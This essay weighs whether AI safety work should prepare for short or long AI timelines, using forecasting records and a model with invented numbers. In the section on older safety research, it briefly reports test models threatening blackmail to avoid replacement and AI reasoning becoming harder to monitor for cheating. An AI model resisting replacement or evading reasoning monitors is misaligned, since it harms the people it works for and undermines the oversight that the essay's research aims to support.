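In a reply to the essay, Ord agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it proved less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do vastly more work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing. Work done on the question now then loses about half its expected value. A 90% chance of AI doing that work would cut the value tenfold. Some topics are more than twice as good as others, so a halving often won't change which one a researcher should choose. Ord also thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure that AI would help in time, because people outside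 the leading companies might not have access to the best tools, the answer might be needed early, or AI might become excellent at engineering long before it was any good at philosophy.

One of the essay's co-authors disagreed with the 90% figure. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. His point seems right for questions that come up only after a long period of AI-assisted research. On a short timeline with a fast takeoff, there may be no such period, so expecting help from AI reduces the value of present research most on long timelines.

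The best reply to all these forms of the objection is that better understanding can reveal better things to do. Forethought suggests that another decade or two of progress might uncover much better ways to improve the future. A newly discovered danger starts with almost nobody working on it, as AI-enabled coups did, whereas Cotton-Barratt's calculation treats the "later" problem as a single task on which work accumulates. If someone discovers a comparable danger in 2040, a small group could again make a large difference, even in a world that spends far more on AI safety.

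But a larger and better-informed field would also notice the new danger sooner, so the group might not be the only one working on it for long. An opportunity that appears in 2040 mostly raises the value of work done in 2040. It gives someone deciding what to do in 2026 a reason to make sure that money, trained people and trusted institutions will be available then, but it adds much less to the value of a technical paper she could write now.

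MacAskill and Taylor do not claim that the reply succeeds. They expect that people could reduce takeover risk more on short timelines, but they are unsure whether people could improve the rest of the future more on short timelines or on long ones. They still tentatively advise people working to improve the rest of the future to focus on long timelines, because that work helps only if humans keep control of AI, which they think is more likely if AI arrives later.

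## Do the two effects cancel?

If people can aim better on a short timeline and learn more on a long one, the two advantages might simply offset each other. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, put the wider question to an online forum. Kokotajlo, now one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, had come to expect AI sooner than before, and he and his colleagues were rethinking their priorities. In the discussion that followed, he gave his own view of how knowledge affects the choice:

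1. The closer people are to the arrival of transformative AI, the more they know about how to make it go well.
2. So they keep learning as they wait, whatever the timeline. This seems to favour long timelines, which include more years of waiting.
3. On a short timeline AI is already close, so people today know more about what it will be like.
4. On a long timeline they know less today, and must wait for years just to catch up with what they would already know if the timeline were short.
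5. The extra years therefore go mostly into making up for a worse start, and the two effects "roughly cancel out".

He said he was unsure of the conclusion, and he did not think the timelines were equally worth preparing for. He leaned towards giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, mainly because he expected to have more influence if AI came soon. He expected his ideas to do good only if they passed from person to person until they reached someone who was building AI or deciding whether to deploy it. That chain was short in the United States, and he thought AI was more likely to come from Asia if it came later.

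Another participant doubted that a national trend could predict one person's influence, just as a country's GDP is a poor guide to one citizen's income. This participant also expected to be better at finding new ideas than at influencing large institutions, and so to matter most if AI came from a new insight. Kokotajlo thought this was more likely on a long timeline. So even if the two effects on knowledge cancel, people with different skills and contacts may have good reason to prepare for different dates.

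### What the argument assumes

Step 4 works only if the amount people know is a function f(d) that depends only on d, the number of years left before AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2046, people will take eighteen years, until 2044, to reach f(2), the amount they know today if AI arrives in 2028. In both cases they know f(0) when AI arrives, so the two effects cancel exactly.

Some knowledge does behave this way. By 2044 anyone will be able to read in the news which companies lead in AI. But a theorem proved in 2030 will still be true in 2046, and it will come too late for people who face AI in 2028. If knowledge also has a part g that grows with the calendar year, people know f(0) + g(2028) at an early arrival and f(0) + g(2046) at a late one. The f(0) terms cancel, which leaves people at the late arrival ahead by g(2046) − g(2028).

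The assumption is also odd if taken literally, because people would know f(0) at arrival whether a thousand of them had worked on the problem or none. It makes more sense as a rough description of how much people usually know at each distance from arrival, given a normal amount of research. But then it can't be used to estimate what an extra year of research would add.

Step 3 also needs some care. People today hold the same beliefs whichever timeline is true, because they don't know which one they are on. But how many of those beliefs will still be right when AI arrives depends on the timeline.

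Even on a short timeline, some predictions will be wrong. In 2020, Kokotajlo guessed that if transformative AI came within seven years, there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build it, a 20% chance that DeepMind would, and a 40% chance that someone else would. Another participant asked how anyone could rule out the teams behind Facebook's news feed or a trading firm's algorithms, which also had money and reasons to model the world well. Neither mentioned Anthropic, because it did not yet exist.

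### Steering towards a distant target

One answer in the discussion compared the future to a chaotic system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sensitivity to tiny changes in starting conditions as a typical feature of chaos. In such a system, a small push can lead almost anywhere in the long run, but nobody can work out which push leads to the outcome they want. The short-term effect of a push is much easier to predict, but it is small.

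Suppose every small difference doubles each year. The effect of an action taken today then grows fourfold in two years and about a millionfold in twenty, but so does every error in the planner's estimate of the present. To hit a target twenty years away as accurately as one two years away, she would need to know the present about 260,000 times more precisely.

The same answer therefore recommended gathering resources that are useful for many purposes, and more so the further away the target is. It drew on instrumental convergence, the idea that people or machines with very different goals tend to seek the same resources. It stressed knowledge, meaning general models of how the world works rather than anything tied to one expected path for AI.

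The essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* illustrates why knowledge might be scarcer than power. An American president can give orders to many people but can't order a virus to stop replicating. Some set of orders would probably end an epidemic or raise GDP at little cost, but no president has known what it is. This is a good argument for knowledge, though not for general knowledge in particular, because ending an epidemic requires knowing a lot about one virus and one health system.

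Kokotajlo replied that a short timeline differs from a short period. An action taken today may ordinarily change the world only a little by 2028. But if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the most important decisions will be made by then, and a small change to one of them could matter enormously. The other participant was less hopeful, saying that if companies can make money by building AI and the technical ideas are public, outsiders may be able to do little to stop it.

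A third view was that the long run is a series of short runs, so people influence a distant outcome by having influence at the pivotal moments along the way. Someone replied that this requires knowing which moments are pivotal and being in a position to act when they come. A person who can't count on either can still help ensure that well-informed people are present at those moments.

### A model with invented numbers

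A small model can separate the quantities that Kokotajlo's argument runs together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a field does one unit of work a year, at a steady pace, until AI arrives. A unit of work done d years before arrival is worth

exp(−0.10d) × exp(−0.03d) = exp(−0.13d)

on the day AI arrives. The 0.10 is for aim. Each extra year of distance makes the work about 10% less well directed, because people know less about what they are preparing for. The 0.03 is for depreciation, the yearly rate at which existing knowledge loses its usefulness, so a finished result loses about 3% of its value each year. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since both come from AI changing, but only their sum affects the results.

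Adding up all the work done between now and an arrival T years away gives the total gathered:

K = (1 − exp(−0.13T)) / 0.13

| AI arrives in | Value at arrival of a unit of work done today | Total gathered by arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 0.27 | 5.6 |
| 20 years | 0.07 | 7.1 |

A unit of work done today is worth ten times as much if AI arrives in two years as it is if AI arrives in twenty, but the field gathers four times as much knowledge by the later date. Present work is therefore better aimed on short timelines, even though the world will know more in total if it has longer to learn.

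The total also levels off and never exceeds 7.7 units, because the oldest work keeps losing value. Lengthening the wait from two years to twenty adds 5.4 units, but another twenty years would add only 0.5.

The table leaves out what people already know, and whether Kokotajlo was right about the total depends on this. Suppose a very old field has always done one unit of work a year. By the same formula, all its past work would be worth 7.7 units if AI arrived today. If AI arrives in ten years instead, that past work is worth only 2.1 units, but the field has gained 5.6 new units, so the total is still 7.7. The total is the same for every arrival date because the gains and losses cancel exactly, as his argument implies.

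AI safety is a young field that has grown quickly, so its past work is small compared with what it now does each year. If that past work were worth 3 units today, the field would have 4.1 units in two years, 6.4 in ten and 7.3 in twenty. The world would then know nearly twice as much if AI arrived in twenty years as it would if AI arrived in two, and more than that if the field kept growing.

None of this affects the middle column. Even in the very old field, where total knowledge is the same at every date, an extra unit of work today is worth ten times as much on the short timeline as on the long one.

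### Easy problems and hard ones

The model so far treats every unit of knowledge as equally useful. But if people are already almost certain to succeed, another unit hardly helps, and it hardly helps either if they are almost certain to fail. One way to include this is to give the chance of success an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(K − K0)))

K is the total new knowledge gathered from now until arrival, as in the table, and K0 is the amount that would give an even chance. Harder problems have a higher K0.

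If P is the chance of success, a little extra work today raises it by P × (1 − P) × exp(−0.13T) per unit of work. Suppose K0 is 2 and AI arrives in two years. The field gathers 1.8 units, so P is 44% and the increase per unit is 0.44 × 0.56 × 0.77, or about 0.19. If the field has a thousand researchers, one more researcher working for a year adds a thousandth of a unit and raises the chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points.

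| | Arrival in 2 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (K0 = 2): chance of success | 44% | 97% | 99.4% |
| Easy problem: value of extra work today | 0.19 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| Hard problem (K0 = 8): chance of success | 0.2% | 8% | 29% |
| Hard problem: value of extra work today | 0.0015 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

If the problem is easy, extra work is worth far more on the short timeline, because the field would solve the problem anyway if it had ten years. If the problem is hard, extra work is worth most on the medium timeline and least on the short one, because two years of work leave the field so far from a solution that a little more makes almost no difference. One participant in the 2020 discussion had reached a similar preference for different reasons, and planned to concentrate on AI arriving in 4 to 25 years. That person expected to have little influence over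 anything sooner, and today's plans to be much less relevant to anything later.

With these numbers, extra work is worth most on the short timeline when K0 is below about 4.4, on the medium timeline when K0 is between 4.4 and 9, and on the long timeline when it is above 9. It is worth the same on the short and long timelines only when K0 is about 5.8, so a small change in the difficulty of the problem breaks the tie.

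Kokotajlo used similar reasoning about warning shots, meaning AI accidents serious enough to alarm people but that leave them time to respond. If the chance of success was 1% without them and 10% with them, he thought he would probably do more good by preparing for the case with warnings. On the S-shaped curve, an extra unit of knowledge raises the chance of success about nine times as much at 10% as at 1%.

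He counted this in favour of short timelines. He expected takeoff to be faster if AI came later, because more computing power would be available and a sudden new idea was more likely to be the cause. If a later arrival instead meant a slower takeoff and more warnings, the same reasoning would favour long timelines.

Making AI safe may also be harder on some timelines than others. The 2020 discussion raised the possibility that AI built with familiar methods is harder to make safe than AI with a more transparent design, and that familiar methods are more likely if AI comes soon. But if AI comes late, engineers may have enough computing power to produce it by brute force, for example by imitating evolution, without understanding the result. The discussion concluded that this favours long timelines only weakly. Existing knowledge could favour short timelines, because more of it would still apply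 and there would be less left to find out.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

A planner who isn't sure whether the problem is easy or hard can average the two cases. If she gives each a 50% chance, extra work today is worth about 0.096 on the short timeline, 0.014 on the medium and 0.008 on the long. The easy case contributes most to the average because a little more work in the next two years could determine whether the problem gets solved. Extra work would be worth most on the medium timeline only if she were more than about 90% sure that the problem was hard.

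That result depends on the easy problem being just hard enough. With K0 at 2, the field has about an even chance of solving it in two years. If the field instead had a 99% chance of solving it even on the short timeline, extra work would achieve little in the easy case on any timeline, and the medium timeline would come first at even odds.

She might know even less about K0 and consider every value over a very wide range equally likely. The S-shaped curve then averages out, and the values of extra work are in the ratio 0.77 to 0.27 to 0.07, the same as if difficulty were ignored.

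Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. This gives the short timeline a larger lead, making extra work about 9 times as valuable on it as on the medium timeline and 42 times as valuable as on the long one. He warned that a different assumption about how fast returns diminish could change his conclusions substantially, and he recommended that anyone with a better idea of the difficulty put it into the model directly.

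So a strong preference for long timelines usually requires a confident belief about how hard alignment is, such as that two years is hopeless but twenty might be enough. Believing only that alignment might be very hard is not sufficient, because it might also turn out to be fairly easy, and that possibility favours the short timeline.

Cotton-Barratt also reached a conclusion that fits Kokotajlo's guess quite well. After including the lower probability of an early arrival, he found no reason in his models to think that work on either period was hundreds of times better than work on the other. An unusually good opportunity in one period would therefore often be better than a typical one in the other. Someone who has found such an opportunity may not need to settle the general question first.

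### Specific and general knowledge

Some knowledge lasts much longer than the rest, a difference the model has so far ignored. Specific knowledge is tied to particular AI methods, companies or political conditions. General knowledge, such as mathematics, philosophy and an understanding of institutions, stays useful whatever kind of AI arrives. Many findings contain both. If an inspector learns how to get honest answers from one company's safety team, the names and procedures will soon be out of date, but she may also have learned something about why employees hide problems.

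The amount of time left affects how general a researcher's work can be. Cotton-Barratt suggested that if AI comes soon, people might do best to assume a particular kind of AI, so that they solve at least some cases. With more time, they might prefer a more comprehensive approach.

To include this choice in the model, suppose that each year the field can do either specific work, which loses value as before, or general work, which is worth 0.3 units at arrival no matter when people do it. If AI is two years away, specific work is the better choice because it is worth 0.77. If AI is twenty years away, specific work is worth only 0.07, and general work is worth about four times as much. The best plan is to do general work until about nine years before arrival and specific work after that. This raises the total on the long timeline from 7.1 units to 8.6 and makes almost no difference on the other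 two.

The table below uses the hard problem with K0 at 8. Its last row leaves out general work again and raises depreciation from 0.03 to 0.20 a year.

| Value of extra work today on the hard problem | Arrival in 2 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0015 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| With general work available | 0.0015 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| With faster depreciation | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |

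The long timeline moves into first place if the work is general and keeps its value. If the work loses value faster, the short timeline ranks first despite its tiny chance of success, because almost nothing that people learn today would still be useful by the later dates.

The case for general knowledge holds only if the extra work adds to what people would learn anyway. Mathematicians, economists and historians will learn a great deal by 2046 whether or not anyone is worried about AI. Suppose their work gives the AI safety field an extra 0.2 units a year. If AI arrives in twenty years, the field has four more units than in the original model, and its chance of solving the hard problem rises from 29% to 96%. But the value of extra specific work today on that timeline falls from 0.015 to 0.003, because success is so likely without it. In this example, general knowledge from other people therefore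 gives a safety researcher less reason to work on the long timeline.

Anyone who wants to prepare for 2046 by doing general work therefore has to find work that is useful for AI and that other fields would not do in time anyway. Kokotajlo's critics in 2020 gave no examples of such work. A theory of how to check the reasoning of a system much more intelligent than its inspectors might qualify, if someone could make progress on it without knowing how the system will work. If progress depends on the system's design, the theory is specific knowledge and will lose value like other specific knowledge.

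The answer then depends heavily on how fast specific knowledge loses its value. In the original model with the hard problem, extra work is worth more on the short timeline than on the medium one once depreciation exceeds about 0.15 a year, five times the model's starting rate.

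## How fast does knowledge about future AI go out of date?

In the invented model, the short timeline overtakes the medium one on the hard problem if work done five years before transformative AI arrives keeps less than about 29% of its value. Nobody has measured the real figure, so Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer had to assume a yearly rate of loss for their model of AI safety spending. The nearest thing to evidence is the record of old forecasts, old safety research and people who prepared early for other dangers.

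### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely can predict fairly well how AI will score on tests a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

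| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
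| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's effects less accurately than most of its benchmark scores. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. The survey had given them an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI estimates that they would have forecast only about $19 billion even with a current one. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

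The results also did little to show whose long-term view was right, because people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later.

How often a forecaster is right depends partly on how bold the predictions are. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 69 one-year predictions made since 2018, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, but it deliberately favors events that are unlikely in any one year, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. Some bold predictions fail because they set too early a date. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another person's 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

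Other forecasts prove too slow within weeks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) looks back at predictions from mid-January about how long a software task AI could complete half the time. By early March, they already looked clearly too conservative.

### *AI 2027* as a test

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a harder test because it tells a whole story. In it, a leading American company automates all its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims would have been more likely to come true.

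In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual speed of progress on each quantity with the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. The group had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion by October, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.

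The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The group preferred to average by category first, which gives 65%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew slightly faster than in a central run of the group's own forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as the line on the group's original published graph, which contained an error.

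In a second grading in the summer of 2026, the pace was roughly 70–90%. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had by then dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

At a pace of 65%, something expected in twelve months arrives in about eighteen. A planner who relied on the scenario would have prepared too early, which is a much smaller problem than preparing for the wrong thing. The group judged that most of its descriptions of 2025 had held up, including useful but unreliable AI agents and coding tools that work with little supervision.

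The scenario's predictions about rivalry and politics were less accurate. In the scenario, the leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its competitors, but in early 2026 the group estimated the real lead at no more than two months. The Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 in the scenario and makes computing power a high priority. The group thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The scenario was closer on the gap between American and Chinese models. It put Chinese models about six months behind, and by one measure they were about four months behind.

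### Three to five years ahead

Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covers a longer period. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and described one possible course of events, year by year, from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Predictions | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
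|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% to 44% in two years. If partly right predictions count as half, the share falls from 83% to 56%. These are yearly loss rates of about 0.29 and 0.20. The invented model's 29% threshold is equivalent to a yearly rate of about 0.25, which is between the two, so the conclusion would depend on how the grader scores partly right predictions.

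Neither rate is very reliable. One person graded all 35 predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and only nine of them were for the first year. The evaluation also lists Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would release a substantially bigger model in 2024 as one of the most impressive. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) counts the same prediction as a miss because some companies did train bigger models.

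Kokotajlo was best at predicting what engineers would do next. He expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in groups whose members check each other's output. Versions of all three now exist. He told Collier that at each stage he had asked himself what the obvious next step was, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

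He was less accurate about how engineers would do it. He thought they would train AI agents on video games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, and AI propaganda to drive liberals and conservatives onto separate online systems by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than he expected.

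Someone who trusted the essay in 2021 would have done well to study how to supervise chatbots and agents, but would have wasted effort on AI trained through games. The person who graded the essay thought its technical claims were generally more accurate than its claims about society. *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar weak point. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade.

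Years may be a poor measure of how far ahead someone is looking. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers less time than the 2021 essay but more technological change, including new AI designs and AI that speeds up its own development. If knowledge goes out of date with each change like these, a two-year forecast made during rapid progress could age as badly as a five-year forecast made when progress is slower.

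Selection also makes Kokotajlo's 2021 essay look better than it should, since people chose to grade it partly because it seemed to have come true. If a thousand people write five-year scenarios and each has a 1% chance of looking prescient by luck, about ten of them will. *AI 2027* is less affected by this selection because it was well known before anyone could check it, although the group grades its own predictions.

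Forecasts by larger groups, which don't rely on one person's luck, missed more of the recent progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Four of the questions that have since come due concerned AI. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then.

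The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000.

Across the 38 questions that had come due, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This suggests that trends may be among the more durable knowledge about AI, at least for a few years, but few trends can last twenty years. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would pass $75 trillion by the end of 2030, more than half of the world's current annual output.

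The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Only three problems separated the one-year forecast from the five-year one, and progress on so small a set can easily look faster or slower than it is. But the panel's experts seem to have changed their minds more broadly too, since the institute found that they raised their expectations of AI's overall impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

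An error in a growth rate compounds, so it makes a five-year forecast far less accurate than a one-year forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, partly by estimating how much computing power its training would need. According to Scott Alexander's recent look back at her forecast, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power their money would buy. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. At those rates, her estimate of efficiency would be too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year and 65 after five.

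### Ten years and more

Forecasters outside AI also become less accurate as they look further ahead, but how quickly depends on the subject. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change.

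Specialists beat other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage, so AI experts' knowledge may last longer if they predict AI better than outsiders do over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, they did better on the four AI results but still gave those results only about a one-in-four chance, which is weak support for expecting their knowledge to last.

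Tetlock and colleagues also made long-range forecasting easier than usual by choosing things that change slowly. Fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years. AI changes much faster than borders do, so their findings probably make twenty-year AI forecasts look more reliable than they are. The researchers also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and too little time for forecasters to think as limitations, and they present the results mainly as a reason to do better studies.

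People often underestimate how quickly small yearly risks add up. Suppose a leading AI company has a 15% chance each year of losing its position for good. It has a 72% chance of still leading after two years, but only a 4% chance after twenty. Someone who thinks of the company as secure may estimate nearly the same chance for both dates.

We can learn little about long-range forecasting from older forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most were hard to learn from. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but whether a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use by 1991 was right depends on what "wide" means. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their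 results with. Muehlhauser also thought that people exaggerated Tetlock's earlier finding that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. Accuracy did decline, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

The person who graded Kokotajlo's essay gave its predictions an average of 1.43 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2. A separate project had used the same scale to grade Isaac Asimov's predictions, which looked an average of 36 years ahead, and gave them 0.82. The grader warned that the comparison was somewhat unfair to Asimov because his predictions looked further ahead. It also covers only two people, both already known for their predictions. Still, Asimov's score was well above zero, so a planner for 2046 need not assume that everything she believes will turn out to be wrong.

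### What is left of older safety research

Research can stay useful after the forecast behind it has failed. It can also lose its use while remaining perfectly correct.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of instrumental convergence, including reasons for an AI to resist being shut down. He was writing about rational machines that rewrite themselves, not language models, but researchers still test for the behaviour he described. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into a fictional office, and some of them threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The situation was contrived, and it doesn't prove that the models acted for Omohundro's reasons. Still, seventeen years later, his idea was a good guide to what to test for.

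Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) has lasted only in part. Ng and Russell proposed that a machine could work out what someone wants by watching what that person does. Companies still try to learn goals from human behaviour, usually by asking people which of two answers they prefer, but they do not train language models with the paper's algorithms, which Ng and Russell tested on small artificial problems.

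Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI worked on a more abstract problem in 2013. They asked how an AI that reasons by formal proof could trust a rewritten version of itself, given that a theorem in logic limits what such a system can prove about its own reasoning. Their mathematics is still sound, but it has had little practical use so far because companies now build AI by training neural networks on data, and these networks do not prove their successors safe. So even general knowledge that stays true can lose its value on a long timeline if it doesn't apply to the AI that people build.

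Some later ideas stayed closer to practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. They trained one network to predict the answers, then rewarded a second network for behavior that the first predicted people would like. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Companies later applied the method to language models and still use versions of it, although other AI models and automated checks now supply much of the feedback.

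Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge, who might spot errors that neither a person nor a single AI would have pointed out. Debate is still a research subject and has not become a standard part of training. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute was studying how it might help show that a system is safe. If debate becomes standard by 2046, it will have proved more useful on a long timeline than its record so far suggests.

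Reading an AI's written reasoning has been in use as a safety method for less time. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that language models solve harder problems when they write out the steps. Safety researchers could then read those steps for signs of cheating. In July 2025 a large group of researchers, including some from leading AI companies, warned that this method was fragile, because further training might make the written steps a worse guide to what the AI was doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a new model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

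The method still has some use, since reasoning that is harder to read can still reveal some cheating. But a safety plan that depended on it became less reliable within five years of the 2022 result, even though the companies and the general way of building AI stayed much the same. Taylor's condition on solutions would lead us to expect this kind of failure, because the method depends on a feature of current models that more capable ones may not share.

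These six examples can't show how fast knowledge goes out of date per year, because they are all well-known ideas, and people tend to remember ideas that lasted. A proper estimate would require drawing a random sample of safety papers from, say, 2010 and 2018 and checking how much of their content researchers still use. Even that would miss people who wrote a forgotten paper and went on to do something important.

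### People who acted years ahead

In 2020 AI Impacts spent roughly 10 to 20 hours looking for what it called prescient actions. These were specific efforts to deal with a severe and complex problem decades ahead, when scientists in general were not yet worried about it. To count, an effort also had to be made without a similar problem to learn from or feedback on whether it was working. AI Impacts found no clear example, but it found six cases that might qualify after more investigation.

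This is only weak evidence that early action fails. The search was short, and its conditions exclude many sensible preparations, since people facing a distant problem can often learn from an older one. If someone prevents a disaster thirty years in advance, historians may never learn that there was anything to prevent. But failures also go unrecorded, because few people write about someone who spent their life preparing for a danger that never came.

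In a 2015 study for MIRI, Katja Grace examined two of the best-known candidates. One was the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb. He patented the idea and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, because he feared what Germany might do with it.

Szilard had foreseen the physics and the political danger, but he didn't know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He spent years on unsuitable ones, such as beryllium and indium, and by late 1938 had nearly given up. Then chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. Keeping his patent secret had not held them back, because they didn't need it.

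His efforts after that discovery were better aimed. In 1939 he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. A French group published anyway, but in 1940 Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold measurements of how well graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists later concluded, wrongly, that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. They might have avoided this mistake if they had seen Fermi's figures.

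Szilard's early start still had some value, because in 1939 he understood at once what the splitting of uranium could lead to. His most useful action came about five years before the first bomb, when he knew which element and which measurements mattered. But his example is also subject to selection bias, because it is famous only since other people built the weapon he feared. A physicist who kept a harmless idea secret in 1933 would probably not be the subject of a case study.

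Grace's other case was the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where about 140 people, most of them scientists, discussed safety rules for moving genes between organisms. They recommended stricter laboratory precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Laboratories could already do some of the experiments, and leading researchers had called for a pause the year before. So the scientists were not acting decades ahead, although many people remember Asilomar as an example of foresight.

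The scientists therefore knew which organisms and techniques the rules had to cover, and most of the people who would have to follow them were in their own profession. They could also learn quickly from experience. Within a few years, evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and the American government relaxed its rules. Their situation was much more like preparing for AI in 2028 than for AI in 2046, except that they were able to pause the work while they decided what to do.

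## Is most of the learning done early or close to arrival?

AI safety researchers may not be able to learn as quickly as the scientists at Asilomar did until they have the actual system to experiment on. If most of the useful learning happens then, the extra years of a long timeline are worth less than they seem.

Imagine that launching transformative AI today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Before the final system exists, research lowers that risk by 1% of its current value each year. Once researchers have the system, they halve the risk in the first year. Ten more years of early work would reduce the risk from 20% to 18%, while delaying the launch for one year after the system exists would reduce it to 10%. But if early work lowered the risk by 10% a year, ten years of it would reduce the risk to 7%, and a long timeline would be much safer than a short one.

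A government considering a delay needs to know which of these cases is closer to the truth, because it may get only one chance to pause development. If people will learn nearly everything late, as Ord's point about nearsightedness might suggest, a researcher's most useful work this year may be to make sure that others can learn quickly then.

### The basic waiting problem

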